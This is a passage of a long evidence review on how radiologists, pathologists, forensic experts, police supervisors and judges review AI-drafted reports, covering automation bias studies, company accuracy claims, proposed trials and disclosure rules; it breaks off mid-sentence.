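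These results are good evidence against a large fall in quality, but much weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. If drafts caused one additional serious error in every 1,000 reports, the 11,980 reports written from drafts would contain about 12 such errors, but a random sample of 400 would have a two-in-three chance of containing none. A study would need about 7,700 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 1.5%.

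The raters also showed only fair agreement, which makes small differences harder to detect. They scored finished reports, so they may have anchored on the text in the same way as the radiologist who signed it.

Addenda are an even weaker measure, because someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected. At Northwestern, radiologists added them to about 0.13% of reports. Mosaic Clinical Technologies found an error rate of 6.5% in radiologists' own abdominal and skeletal reports, which is about 50 times as high. The hospitals and definitions differ, but most errors evidently never lead to an addendum.

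The Northwestern study illustrates how an error that a radiologist accepts can go uncounted. The researchers tested whether the drafts' text could identify urgent, unexpected cases of pneumothorax (air around a lung that can make it collapse). Radiologists had reported 33 such cases among 97,651 X-rays, and the system missed nine of them. In eight of the nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

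The count of 33 comes from the radiologists' signed reports. If a radiologist had accepted a draft that missed the condition, the signed report would have missed it too, and the case would have counted as a correct negative for the AI. The condition is also too rare for the quality review to have covered it properly. Only about one X-ray in 3,000 shows an urgent case, so a random sample of 800 would probably contain none.

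### A template completed by AI

A template with AI-completed fields falls between a prompt and a full draft. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of eight residents and medical students as they reported 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways. The readers first typed a free-text report, then completed a blank template at least two weeks later, and finally edited a template that an AI model had already filled in. The template asked for the presence and severity of five kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

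The table gives agreement with a panel of six experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reporting mode | Agreement with experts | Seconds per report | Seconds spent fixating on the X-ray, novices | The same, more experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 | 28.4 | 8.1 |
| Blank template | 0.60 | 37 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| AI-completed template | 0.71 | 25 | 8.8 | 6.5 |

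The model alone scored 0.81, so the readers made its answers worse on average. Khoobi and colleagues had introduced the model as a work in progress that might make mistakes, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. The readers' lower score came from relying too little on the AI, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The novices looked at the X-ray for less than a third as long with the AI-completed template as with free text, and they agreed with the experts more. That is worthwhile when the model is right. A shorter look would do harm where the model is wrong, and the researchers did not report accuracy separately for those entries. Most of the drop in viewing time occurred with the blank template, and the further drop when the AI completed it was not statistically significant.

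With both templates, readers tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. Neither template had a field for a pneumothorax or a broken rib, and the accuracy score covered only the findings in the template, so missing either one would not have lowered a reader's score. All the readers also used the reporting modes in the same order, with the AI last, on the same 35 X-rays, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

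### AI prompts on mammograms

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the study that made automation bias a familiar worry in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a prompt, a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

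Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group categorised correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Intermediate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but the most experienced group still misread more than half of the twelve mammograms that had wrong AI suggestions. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure how well they would have done unaided. Those twelve mammograms may also have been harder than the others, in which case the AI caused only part of the fall in accuracy.

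A University of Nottingham study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), compared how experts read mammograms with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with prompts from a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the cases to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it marked as suspicious.

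On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. On the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers recalled fewer of these women despite the false prompts.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that false-positive prompts pose comparatively little risk to a radiologist's judgement. This seems to understate the risk, because at a specificity of 39% the readers would have recalled 61% of the healthy women for further tests.

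Both changes could also have arisen because all the readers worked unaided first and with AI second. If they had become less willing to recall women in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the AI had marked. One way to test this is to check sensitivity for the cancers that the AI did mark, because a general reluctance to recall would tend to lower that too.

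The low scores on some prompts could also have contributed. The system displayed a prompt for any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with AI. A score of 35 may have reassured a reader who was already worried about an area.

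### Gaze and missed cancers

The eye-tracking results suggest that the readers searched a little less thoroughly with AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. On the healthy women it wrongly marked, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected.

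A 6% fall in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half of the detections. Some readers may have looked at the lesion but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Telling experts to look harder would do little to prevent this. Dismissing a lesion for that reason is automation bias in the narrow sense, whereas searching the image less carefully is complacency. Measuring how long each reader looked at the lesion itself would help to distinguish them.

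Other eye-tracking studies suggest that less searching does not always mean worse reading. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used 150 mammograms, half with cancer, and found higher overall accuracy with AI. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the readers in that study spent longer on the lesions and covered less of the breast when using AI. Reading this way is efficient if the AI marks the right place but works poorly if it doesn't. The same article reports a pilot with chest X-rays in which AI boxes instead increased both reading time and coverage of the lungs.

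Studies also differ on whether readers follow an AI's missed findings and false findings at different rates. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and about three quarters of the time when it reported a false one. Their overall performance still improved greatly with the AI, and they were 17 seconds faster per image.

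AI can help experts on average while making them worse in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose that prompts lower readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the AI misses, as in Nottingham. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, sensitivity on the other 90% has to rise by only 3.6 points to make up for this. In the Nottingham test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, sensitivity on the other 26 would have to rise by 17 points.

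The best trial of AI in breast screening suggests that the benefits of AI support can outweigh the harm from automation bias. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. Some radiologists may still have missed a cancer because the AI did not mark it.

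Test sets like Nottingham's, in which two thirds of the women have cancer, are useful for measuring how readers respond to AI errors, but not how often those errors occur in a screening clinic. Readers may also respond differently in the clinic. In an article by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes that readers miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. He puts the prevalence of disease in a North American screening population at about 0.4%.

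### Findings that a draft leaves out

A cancer that the AI fails to mark resembles a finding that a draft leaves out, because in both cases nothing prompts the expert to look. If the Nottingham result carries over to drafts, omissions will do more damage than false findings. The high catch rate for invented statements in the paediatric discharge trial is consistent with this. But nobody in the Nottingham study edited a report, and Acosta and colleagues did not report false findings and omissions separately.

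Radiologists may find it harder to catch a finding the AI missed when they review a drafted report than when they review prompts marked on an image. A draft that misses a small nodule is likely to contain "No suspicious nodule", which gives the radiologist a conclusion to agree with, whereas an unmarked mammogram leaves the radiologist to reach one. However, the draft's negative sentences are explicit claims, so a radiologist can use them as a list of things to verify.

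Screen layout can widen the gap between how well readers catch false findings and how well they catch omissions. The software in Acosta and colleagues' experiment highlighted abnormal findings in the draft, whether they were right or wrong. This helps a reader find a false nodule, but a nodule missing from the draft has no highlighted text. A department could try highlighting the negative sentences that would be most dangerous if wrong, such as "No free air" after an abdominal injury.

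The Nottingham researchers recommend that companies set their systems to miss fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts, since the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more. These aims conflict unless the model improves, because lowering the threshold for a prompt also produces more prompts.

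The equivalent for a draft would be a model that mentions doubtful findings more readily. Mistakes are more serious than with prompts, because a doubtful finding stays in the report unless the radiologist deletes it. A patient could have another scan or a biopsy because of a shadow that nobody believed was abnormal. One compromise would be to display doubtful findings as prompts on the image and add them to the text only if the radiologist accepts them. This seems sensible, but none of these studies has tested it.

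A checklist for omissions, like the one for letters, would help here. For the man who fell from a ladder, it could list just free air, bleeding around the spleen and spinal fractures. The radiologist would look for each on the scan, even if the draft has ruled it out.

### Tumour estimates under time pressure

Pathologists face a similar problem when an AI system gives them a numerical estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked unaided, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The study tested the effect of AI suggestions and did not involve editing reports.

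The percentage matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA. The researchers used a threshold of 25%, the minimum for one common method of sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that is below the threshold, the laboratory may run the test anyway and miss a mutation, and the patient may then receive the wrong treatment.

The AI improved the experts' estimates. Their average distance from the correct value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The experts' decisions at the threshold did not improve in the same way. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these and introduced one in the other 38.

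Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. The AI also may not have caused every reversal. Tumour percentages are difficult to judge by eye, so experts who repeated the task unaided would also have changed some answers, and a second unaided round would have shown how many.

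To measure anchoring, the researchers estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI's number. In simplified form:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

A weight w of 0 means the expert ignores the AI, and a weight of 1 means the expert copies it. In the statistical model, the AI's weight was 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one. Suppose an expert would correctly estimate 17% unaided, and the AI suggests 35%. The final estimate is 24.4% with a weight of 0.41 and 25.6% with a weight of 0.48, which is just over the threshold.

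A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging the expert's and the AI's answers is a good strategy if they are about equally good and make different mistakes. More worryingly, the experts still moved towards inaccurate AI estimates, although less than towards accurate ones.

The reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is stronger, because the researchers measured reliance across nearly all of the estimates. The limit of ten seconds per image is artificial, however. A pathologist who has a tray of slides to finish by evening can choose where to save time, and may save it on the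 cases where the AI's number looks plausible.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in Dratsch's study. Reliance was higher among experts who felt more confident while using the AI, so a reviewer's confidence in a signed report is poor evidence that they checked it.

### Company claims and a trial that could test them

Reports in late 2026 about two companies' products were much more favourable to AI drafts. For Mosaic, expert-confirmed findings rose by an average of about 40% across 50 conditions in 237,905 exams, including increases of 50.4% for pancreatic masses on CT and 46.5% for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Mosaic says two research papers are available through its page for the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America.

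These figures describe what the drafts added, but Mosaic's announcement gives no matching figure for what they left out. Suppose radiologists had reported 100 pancreatic masses, and the drafts listed only 70 of those but also listed 50 others. The drafts would list 120 masses, more than the radiologists' reports, yet a radiologist who deferred to them completely would miss 30 masses that an unaided colleague had found. A company could publish the real numbers from the same data.

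The other report concerns Aidoc's drafting product, First Read. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, writes that in an evaluation of more than 20,000 images, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT and 31% on chest X-rays when clinicians used First Read. This would be more relevant than Mosaic's comparison because it concerns reports that clinicians completed with the AI's help. But for now it is a second-hand company claim. Yesil names no paper or conference abstract as the source and does not explain who judged the discrepancies or what the comparison group was.

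The company figures and the reader studies could both be right. Companies count errors over all cases, most of which have a good draft, while the Nottingham researchers deliberately looked at cases where the AI had failed.

Mammography offers a past reason for caution about early favourable results. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

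A randomised trial could measure the overall benefit and the harm from wrong drafts together. The AI would draft a report for every exam, but the reporting software would show the draft for only a random half. The same radiologists would report both halves. Experts would then read the images without seeing the draft or the signed report, and use later scans, surgery and biopsies to settle difficult cases. Unlike Mosaic's panels, they would also read exams in which neither the AI nor the radiologist had reported anything.

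The hidden drafts would let the researchers identify the cases with a wrong draft in both halves, and compare radiologists who had seen the wrong draft with those who had not. The difference would measure the harm from deferring to a wrong draft, and the same comparison for correct drafts would measure the benefit.

The experts should judge each finding separately, since an overall quality score can hide a serious omission in an otherwise good report. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) did part of this in a study of seven radiologists and 50 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, reported in a conference abstract. They measured agreement on individual conditions, along with the radiologists' confidence and mental effort.

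The trial would need about 5,300 reports in each group to detect a fall from 4% to 3% in the share of reports with a significant error, and somewhat more because reports by the same radiologist tend to be similar. If 4% of drafts were wrong, each group would contain about 210 cases with a wrong draft, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often radiologists got them right. Mosaic's models draft reports for more than three times the trial's total number of exams every day. Most of the cost would come from the expert readings. The trial should last several months, because complacency may grow as radiologists see more correct drafts.

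## Checking AI-drafted forensic reports

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which forensic experts review AI-drafted reports with known errors, so we don't know how many of those errors they would catch. The nearest evidence comes from studies of police supervisors reviewing officers' reports, examiners comparing fingerprints, and members of the public playing investigators or judges.

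### What a court needs from a report

Suppose the hospital's records say "fall from ladder" for the man with the CT scan, but a neighbour tells the police that he never fell and that somebody beat him. The surgeon didn't need to know which was true, because broken ribs need the same treatment either way. A forensic doctor has to write "the patient said that he fell from a ladder", because the court has to decide whether he did. The doctor then has to explain whether the injuries fit a fall, a beating or both.

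A language model that condenses the hospital's records could easily drop the words "the patient said". The date, the ladder and the ribs would still match the records, so a reviewer who checked those details might not notice that the draft presents the patient's claim as fact.

*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) draws the requirements for such reports from American and Canadian professional guidance. Forensic psychiatrists should use all the available information, separate what they have verified from what they have not, and state the limits of their work, such as missing records or the lack of a personal examination. They also have to show how they got from the evidence to the opinion. A clinical note can often omit that reasoning because its readers mainly need to know what the doctor found and did.

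Clinical and forensic reports can differ even when they describe the same images. In the Netherlands, radiologists trained in forensic reporting sometimes write a second report on scans that a hospital has already reported on. *Radiological evidence in legal contexts*, a study of victims of serious violence, compares the two reports to assess what the forensic one adds.

The expert may also have to defend the report under cross-examination months or years later. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), former deputy police chief Christian Quinn says his greatest fear is that an officer, asked about a police report by a defence lawyer, will reply, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

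Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, argues on the same podcast that people remember a report better if they wrote it than if they reviewed it. He and Quinn rely on general research about writing and memory and on their own experience, and they cite no test of officers in court. If they are right, an expert could correct every error in a draft and still struggle to explain a year later why one paragraph gives more weight to the scan than to the neighbour's account.

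### Drafting the report part by part

Forensic reports vary, but most contain a chronology, findings, an interpretation of them and an opinion on the legal question. Michelet and Breitinger (2023), in *ChatGPT, Llama, can you write my report?*, looked for a similar average structure in digital forensics reports, as a step towards testing how far language models could help write them.

Hudon recommends "AI around the report" and opposes having AI write it. AI could transcribe interviews, index documents, build chronologies and summarise records, because the expert can check the results against the documents. The expert should do the reasoning and form the opinion. Hudon acknowledges inferring these recommendations partly from neighbouring fields, since direct research on AI-written forensic psychiatry reports is limited.

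The chronology is the easiest part of an AI-drafted report to defend. Forensic files can run to thousands of pages, and each entry can cite the page it came from. But checking those citations only tests the entries the draft includes. Hudon considers omission arguably the most dangerous error in forensic work, because a draft can omit the one fact that contradicts its narrative and still look balanced. In the ladder case, that fact might be a nurse's note that the man changed his account.

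Clinical studies that Hudon reviews suggest that models leave things out more often than they make things up. Williams and colleagues (2025) found that discharge narratives by GPT-4 Turbo contained slightly fewer invented items than those by physicians (0.23 per narrative, compared with 0.31) but about twice as many omissions (1.75 compared with 0.86). Grolleau and colleagues (2026) examined 100 summaries by the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and found hallucinations in 2 and omissions in 25. The expert has to read the file to find what a chronology has left out, and this removes much of the time saving. A sensible compromise may be to use the AI chronology as an index and still read the whole file before forming an opinion.

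Findings include measurements and descriptions of injuries, which an expert can check against photographs or scans, so it is reasonable for a model to draft them if it can interpret images accurately. *From Description to Diagnostics* tested whether ChatGPT-4 could classify gunshot wounds from photographs. After training, the model was 68% accurate on entrance wounds and 95% accurate on intact skin. At that accuracy, drafts would misclassify about a third of entrance wounds, and the pathologist could anchor on those errors.

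Some findings never reach the model. A psychiatrist may notice that a man answers slowly, or looks at his brother before each reply. If the AI works from an audio transcript, it cannot include these observations in the draft, so the psychiatrist has to remember to add them. Likewise, a police officer who smelled petrol has to remember to add that to the report.

### AI drafts of injury reports

Opinions about AI differ most over interpretation. Hudon would leave it to the expert, but Aydogan, Yıkar and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-4's ability to generate forensic reports*, tested a model on it. They gave ChatGPT-4 20 example cases and a Turkish national guideline on classifying injuries. They tested it on 100 archived cases and 266 new ones, and compared its reports on the new cases with those of forensic medicine assistants. Two specialists judged the accuracy of both sets of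 reports.

The following figures come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, in which OwnYourAI, a consultancy that sells AI services, summarizes the study, so readers should check them against the paper before relying on them.

| What the report had to classify | ChatGPT-4 correct | Assistants correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the injury was life-threatening | 98.7% | 100% |
| Whether simple medical treatment was enough | 97.5% | 99.1% |
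| Bone fractures | 93.4% | 100% |
| Permanent facial scars | 98.7% | 100% |
| Absence of traumatic findings | 95.6% | 100% |
| Loss of a sense or organ function | 100% | 100% |

Only the difference for fractures was statistically significant. ChatGPT-4 got about one in 15 fracture classifications wrong, mostly when a patient had several fractures or when the bone was displaced or had broken through the skin. OwnYourAI attributes these errors mainly to inconsistencies between the clinical notes and the radiology findings, which a forensic expert is supposed to notice and resolve.

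The assistants were more accurate than the model, so a reviewer would have to catch many of the model's errors just to match the existing service. For the question about simple medical treatment, the model was wrong in 2.5% of cases and the assistants in 0.9%, so a reviewer would have to catch 64% of the model's errors (1 − 0.9/2.5) to match the assistants. For fractures, the assistants made no errors, so a reviewer would have to correct every error the model made.

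OwnYourAI's summary recommends the model as a supervised aid for the assistants. That is a reasonable conclusion from the accuracy figures if the supervision works, but the study did not test this. The two specialists' job was to judge the finished reports. An assistant with a queue of cases and a draft that is usually right might behave quite differently.

### The opinion itself

Bérar, Allain and Bouvet (2026), in *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?*, tested models on the part of the report that Hudon most wants to protect. They wrote nine fictional cases of possible medical malpractice, and a panel of three experts agreed on whether each involved a fault, consulting a fourth expert in one case. The researchers gave each case to ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral AI five times each. The models reached the same kind of conclusion as the panel in 86 of 135 answers (64%). A program that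 always answered "no fault" would have matched the panel in 60 of the 135.

In the four clearest cases, all three models agreed with the panel every time. But in all five of its answers about another case, Gemini found no fault with a doctor who had given amoxicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it. None of the models flagged that a general practitioner had failed to prescribe a COVID-19 drug that French guidance recommended. Bérar and colleagues point out that the prompts were in French but didn't say the case took place in France, and the answer might have been correct in another country.

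One of the other errors would be very hard to spot in a draft. In five out of five answers, Mistral AI found an emergency department at fault for not investigating a patient who turned out to have a brain infection. When the researchers cut the case off at the patient's discharge, before anyone knew the diagnosis, it found no fault in any of five answers. Including the outcome apparently changed its verdict on the earlier care. Human experts are prone to the same hindsight bias, so a reviewer might find the draft's reasoning convincing.

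The researchers ran the tests in February 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The panel also decided together, which can hide disagreement, and Bérar and colleagues accept that a real expert could have agreed with the models in two of the cases. The results are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as an estimate of current accuracy.

The best argument for letting AI contribute to opinions is that human experts are unreliable too. Hudon himself compares AI with human experts, who are prone to anchoring, overconfidence and loyalty to the side that hired them. If a future model proved more accurate than the experts, keeping it away from the opinion would deny some defendants a correct report.

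However, greater accuracy would not remove the need for an explanation. A court has to be able to ask why the expert preferred one account to another, and the answer has to be the expert's actual reason for the opinion. An expert who tests the model's argument against the file before adopting it might be able to give that reason, but one who signed the paragraph because it seemed plausible cannot, even if their reports are word for word the same.

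Even polishing the language carries some risk. Hudon would allow it once the expert has formed an opinion, but warns that small changes of wording can alter how certain a report sounds. For example, an editor might shorten "the injuries are consistent with a fall" to "the injuries indicate a fall", which leaves much less room for another explanation, such as a beating.

### Police reports written from body-camera audio

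AI-drafted police reports are the closest large-scale parallel to AI-drafted forensic reports, though police officers are not forensic experts. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and affects decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargains. Draft One, from the American company Axon, turns an officer's body camera audio into a draft, which the officer edits and submits.

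Ian Adams and his colleagues tested how 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, judged AI-assisted reports. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial, without knowing that officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. When asked to identify the AI-assisted reports, they did no better than chance.

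The supervisors rated the two kinds of report about equally overall, but gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, quotes Adams as saying that the difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The approval rate was about 22% for both kinds.

The ACLU takes this as a sign that AI writing does not fool experienced police managers. Adams and his colleagues are less reassured. They point out that the supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete. This was inevitable, because Draft One works only from a transcript and cannot record what the officer saw. The supervisors still approved these reports as often as those written without AI.

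Both readings have some support, but the approvals matter more than the ratings, because a lower mark on a questionnaire does not stop a report from reaching a prosecutor. The supervisors withheld approval from nearly four in five reports of each kind, so they were strict, but apparently not about the problem that the AI had introduced.

The evidence for lower accuracy is moderate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, but accuracy was one of six qualities the supervisors rated, and the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports, but one person's ratings tend to rise and fall together, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The equal approval rates are also uncertain. If the supervisors spread their evaluations evenly, only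 about 89 concerned AI-assisted reports, and the true approval rates could differ by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

The supervisors also rated how accurate a report seemed, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the study does not measure what share of errors supervisors catch. Because an officer had already edited the text, the supervisors' task was closer to a second person's review of a finished report than to an expert's review of a draft. Forensic laboratories have a similar step, called technical review. Promega's *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* argues that laboratories have to adapt such existing practices to the risks of AI, including automation bias. Based on the police evidence, laboratories could ask the second reviewer specifically what the AI could not have known.

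Police departments could measure officers' own checking by comparing each draft with the submitted report, if they kept the drafts. According to EFF (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation's report on Draft One, the officer signs a statement that they have reviewed the draft and made the necessary edits, then copies the text into the report, and the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. The signature shows that the officer claimed to have checked the draft, but nobody can find out what they changed.

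These drafts also may not save time. Adams says on the podcast that a randomised trial of Draft One found no time saving, although about half of the officers who used it believed it had saved them time. A laboratory that asks its experts whether AI drafts help could easily be misled in the same way.

### Fingerprint lists and facial-recognition scores

The best evidence that automated output influences forensic examiners comes from fingerprints. An automated system compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a list of candidates, with the most similar at the top. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled these lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more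 often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

This is automation bias in professional fingerprint examiners. But the system only ranks the candidates, and the examiner still has to compare the prints and write the report. An AI draft could bias examiners more, because it would state the match in a sentence, or less, if writing out the points of similarity made mistakes easier to see, but nobody has tested this.

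Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar experiment with facial recognition and got a more mixed result. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a picture of a robber with three candidates, who were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.21) than the candidate with the lowest (3.20), but they did not identify him more often. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8% the one scored 90 and 33.6% the one scored 84.

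The scores changed how similar the faces looked without changing the decision. All three scores were fairly high, which may have weakened the effect, since 84 out of 100 still sounds like a good match. None of the candidates was the robber, so everyone who picked one was wrong. Most participants also did badly when tested on their memory of the candidates' details, so some may have ignored the scores.

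Background information had a clearer effect in a second task, in which the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes before. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose him, 26.2% chose a man described as already in prison at the time, and 22.6% chose one described as a military veteran. The first task used White faces and the second used Black faces, so the researchers could not tell whether the kind of information or the race of the faces explained the difference between the tasks.

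An AI-drafted chronology can bias an expert even when it is completely accurate, so it is less safe to automate than it looks. A model that summarises a whole police file will include a suspect's earlier convictions unless someone tells it not to, and the expert may then read about them before looking at the photographs. Checking the chronology against the file would not help, because there is no error to find. One remedy is to withhold such information until the expert has recorded a view.

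### Judges and risk scores

Automation bias seems to be weaker and less consistent in judicial decisions than in medicine or aviation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments in which people largely kept to their own judgment. In one, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a computer's prediction and told them the computer was right 68% of the time. Participants changed their answer in only a minority of cases. Knowing the error rate may have made them more sceptical, and they had already committed to an answer.

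People may also follow a system selectively. Green and Chen (2019) found that participants followed a risk score more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a White defendant as low risk. This could look like a mild automation bias when averaged over all defendants, although the effect on particular defendants was larger.

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures could reflect extreme deference, but they don't establish it, because the 3.2% covers all prisoners, including many whom the system may have correctly classified as low risk. To know how much the officials defer, we would need their disagreement rate for the system's wrong assessments.

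Agudo and colleagues' first experiment shows how a low rate of compliance can hide a large effect. They gave 150 members of the public three criminal cases, each with witness testimonies and a verdict from a fictitious AI system. The third verdict contradicted the testimonies, and only 25 participants (16.7%) accepted it.

But participants could also rate the probability of guilt as "medium". Of the 76 who saw the AI's wrong verdict before giving their own, 15 accepted it, 26 gave the answer that the testimonies supported, and 35 chose "medium". When they then had to state their own judgment, 37% gave the supported answer, compared with 66% of the group that had not yet seen the AI's verdict. Seeing the verdict first helped when the AI was right. In the other two cases, 63% of the group that saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided.

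An expert reviewing a forensic draft might change "indicates a fall" to "suggests a fall" when the injuries point to a beating. Because the edit looks like independent judgment, someone counting accepted errors might record it as a correction. A study of forensic reviewers would therefore have to compare the final opinion with what the evidence supports, not just count how often the expert kept the AI's wording.

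The judicial studies mostly tested how lay people respond to a single score or verdict, so they are weak evidence that experts will resist a full draft. They still cast some doubt on whether the large effects found in mammography apply everywhere.

Courts may not catch errors that the expert misses. De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2026), in *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, asked 133 criminal justice professionals to assess one sound and one unsound forensic report. On average, the professionals could not reliably tell the two apart. Those who did not recognise the flaws in the unsound report examined it less critically, particularly if it came from a well-known institution.

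The study did not involve AI, and each participant read only two reports, so the result may depend on how subtle the flaws were. But it suggests that an error in an AI draft would be fairly unlikely to be caught once a reputable laboratory had put its name on the report. De Roo and colleagues recommend consulting a second expert for the other side, and that expert would need access to the original evidence as well as the report.

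### What experts have to disclose about AI use

Disclosure rules differ between courts, and many are new. Hudon summarises several, including those of the Federal Court of Canada, which requires parties to declare AI-generated content in litigation documents. Under its guidance, expert reports should disclose the use of AI in their summary of methods. Whoever signs the report remains responsible for its accuracy.

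The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, issued guidance in 2026 that treats AI-generated analysis or opinion as an extreme risk. Under this guidance, an expert who has AI write the entire report clearly violates their duties. The Academy also recommends that experts record at the time why they used AI, what risks and safeguards they identified, and what they did with the output.

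Experts may also have to tell the person they examine about their use of AI. American ethics guidance requires forensic psychiatrists to explain the purpose of an evaluation and the limits of confidentiality, and Hudon notes that sending the material to an outside AI provider can change who receives it. Guidance for judges in England and Wales warns them to treat anything typed into a public chatbot as published to the world.

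The California law SB 524 requires a disclosure label on every page of an AI-generated police report, according to the blog Fluent Nonsense. Elsewhere, local prosecutors may decide how to handle such reports. Quinn says on the Just Science podcast that some prosecutors refuse to take cases with AI-assisted reports to court, while others want officers to disclose the use of AI from the start.

A label shows the court that AI contributed to a report, but not how. An opinion piece in The Point (2026) describes an expert witness in a lawsuit over a fatal explosion at a Houston factory. 3M faced a claim about its calibration of the factory's gas detectors, and the expert had to judge whether that work met the standard of care. He asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". Seventeen minutes later he had a draft, which opened in an entirely neutral tone.

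Checking every sentence of that draft against the evidence might have removed false statements, but it would not have made the report impartial, because the expert had chosen the conclusion in advance. The opposing side could learn this only from the prompt, which is a good reason to keep prompts. It is more important, though, that experts not ask an AI to write towards a conclusion they have already chosen.

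Hudon recommends recording the product and version, the date, the task, the prompt or template, the source documents, who reviewed the output, what they accepted or rejected, and what limitations remain. The report itself can be much briefer. For the man with the ladder, the forensic doctor might write:

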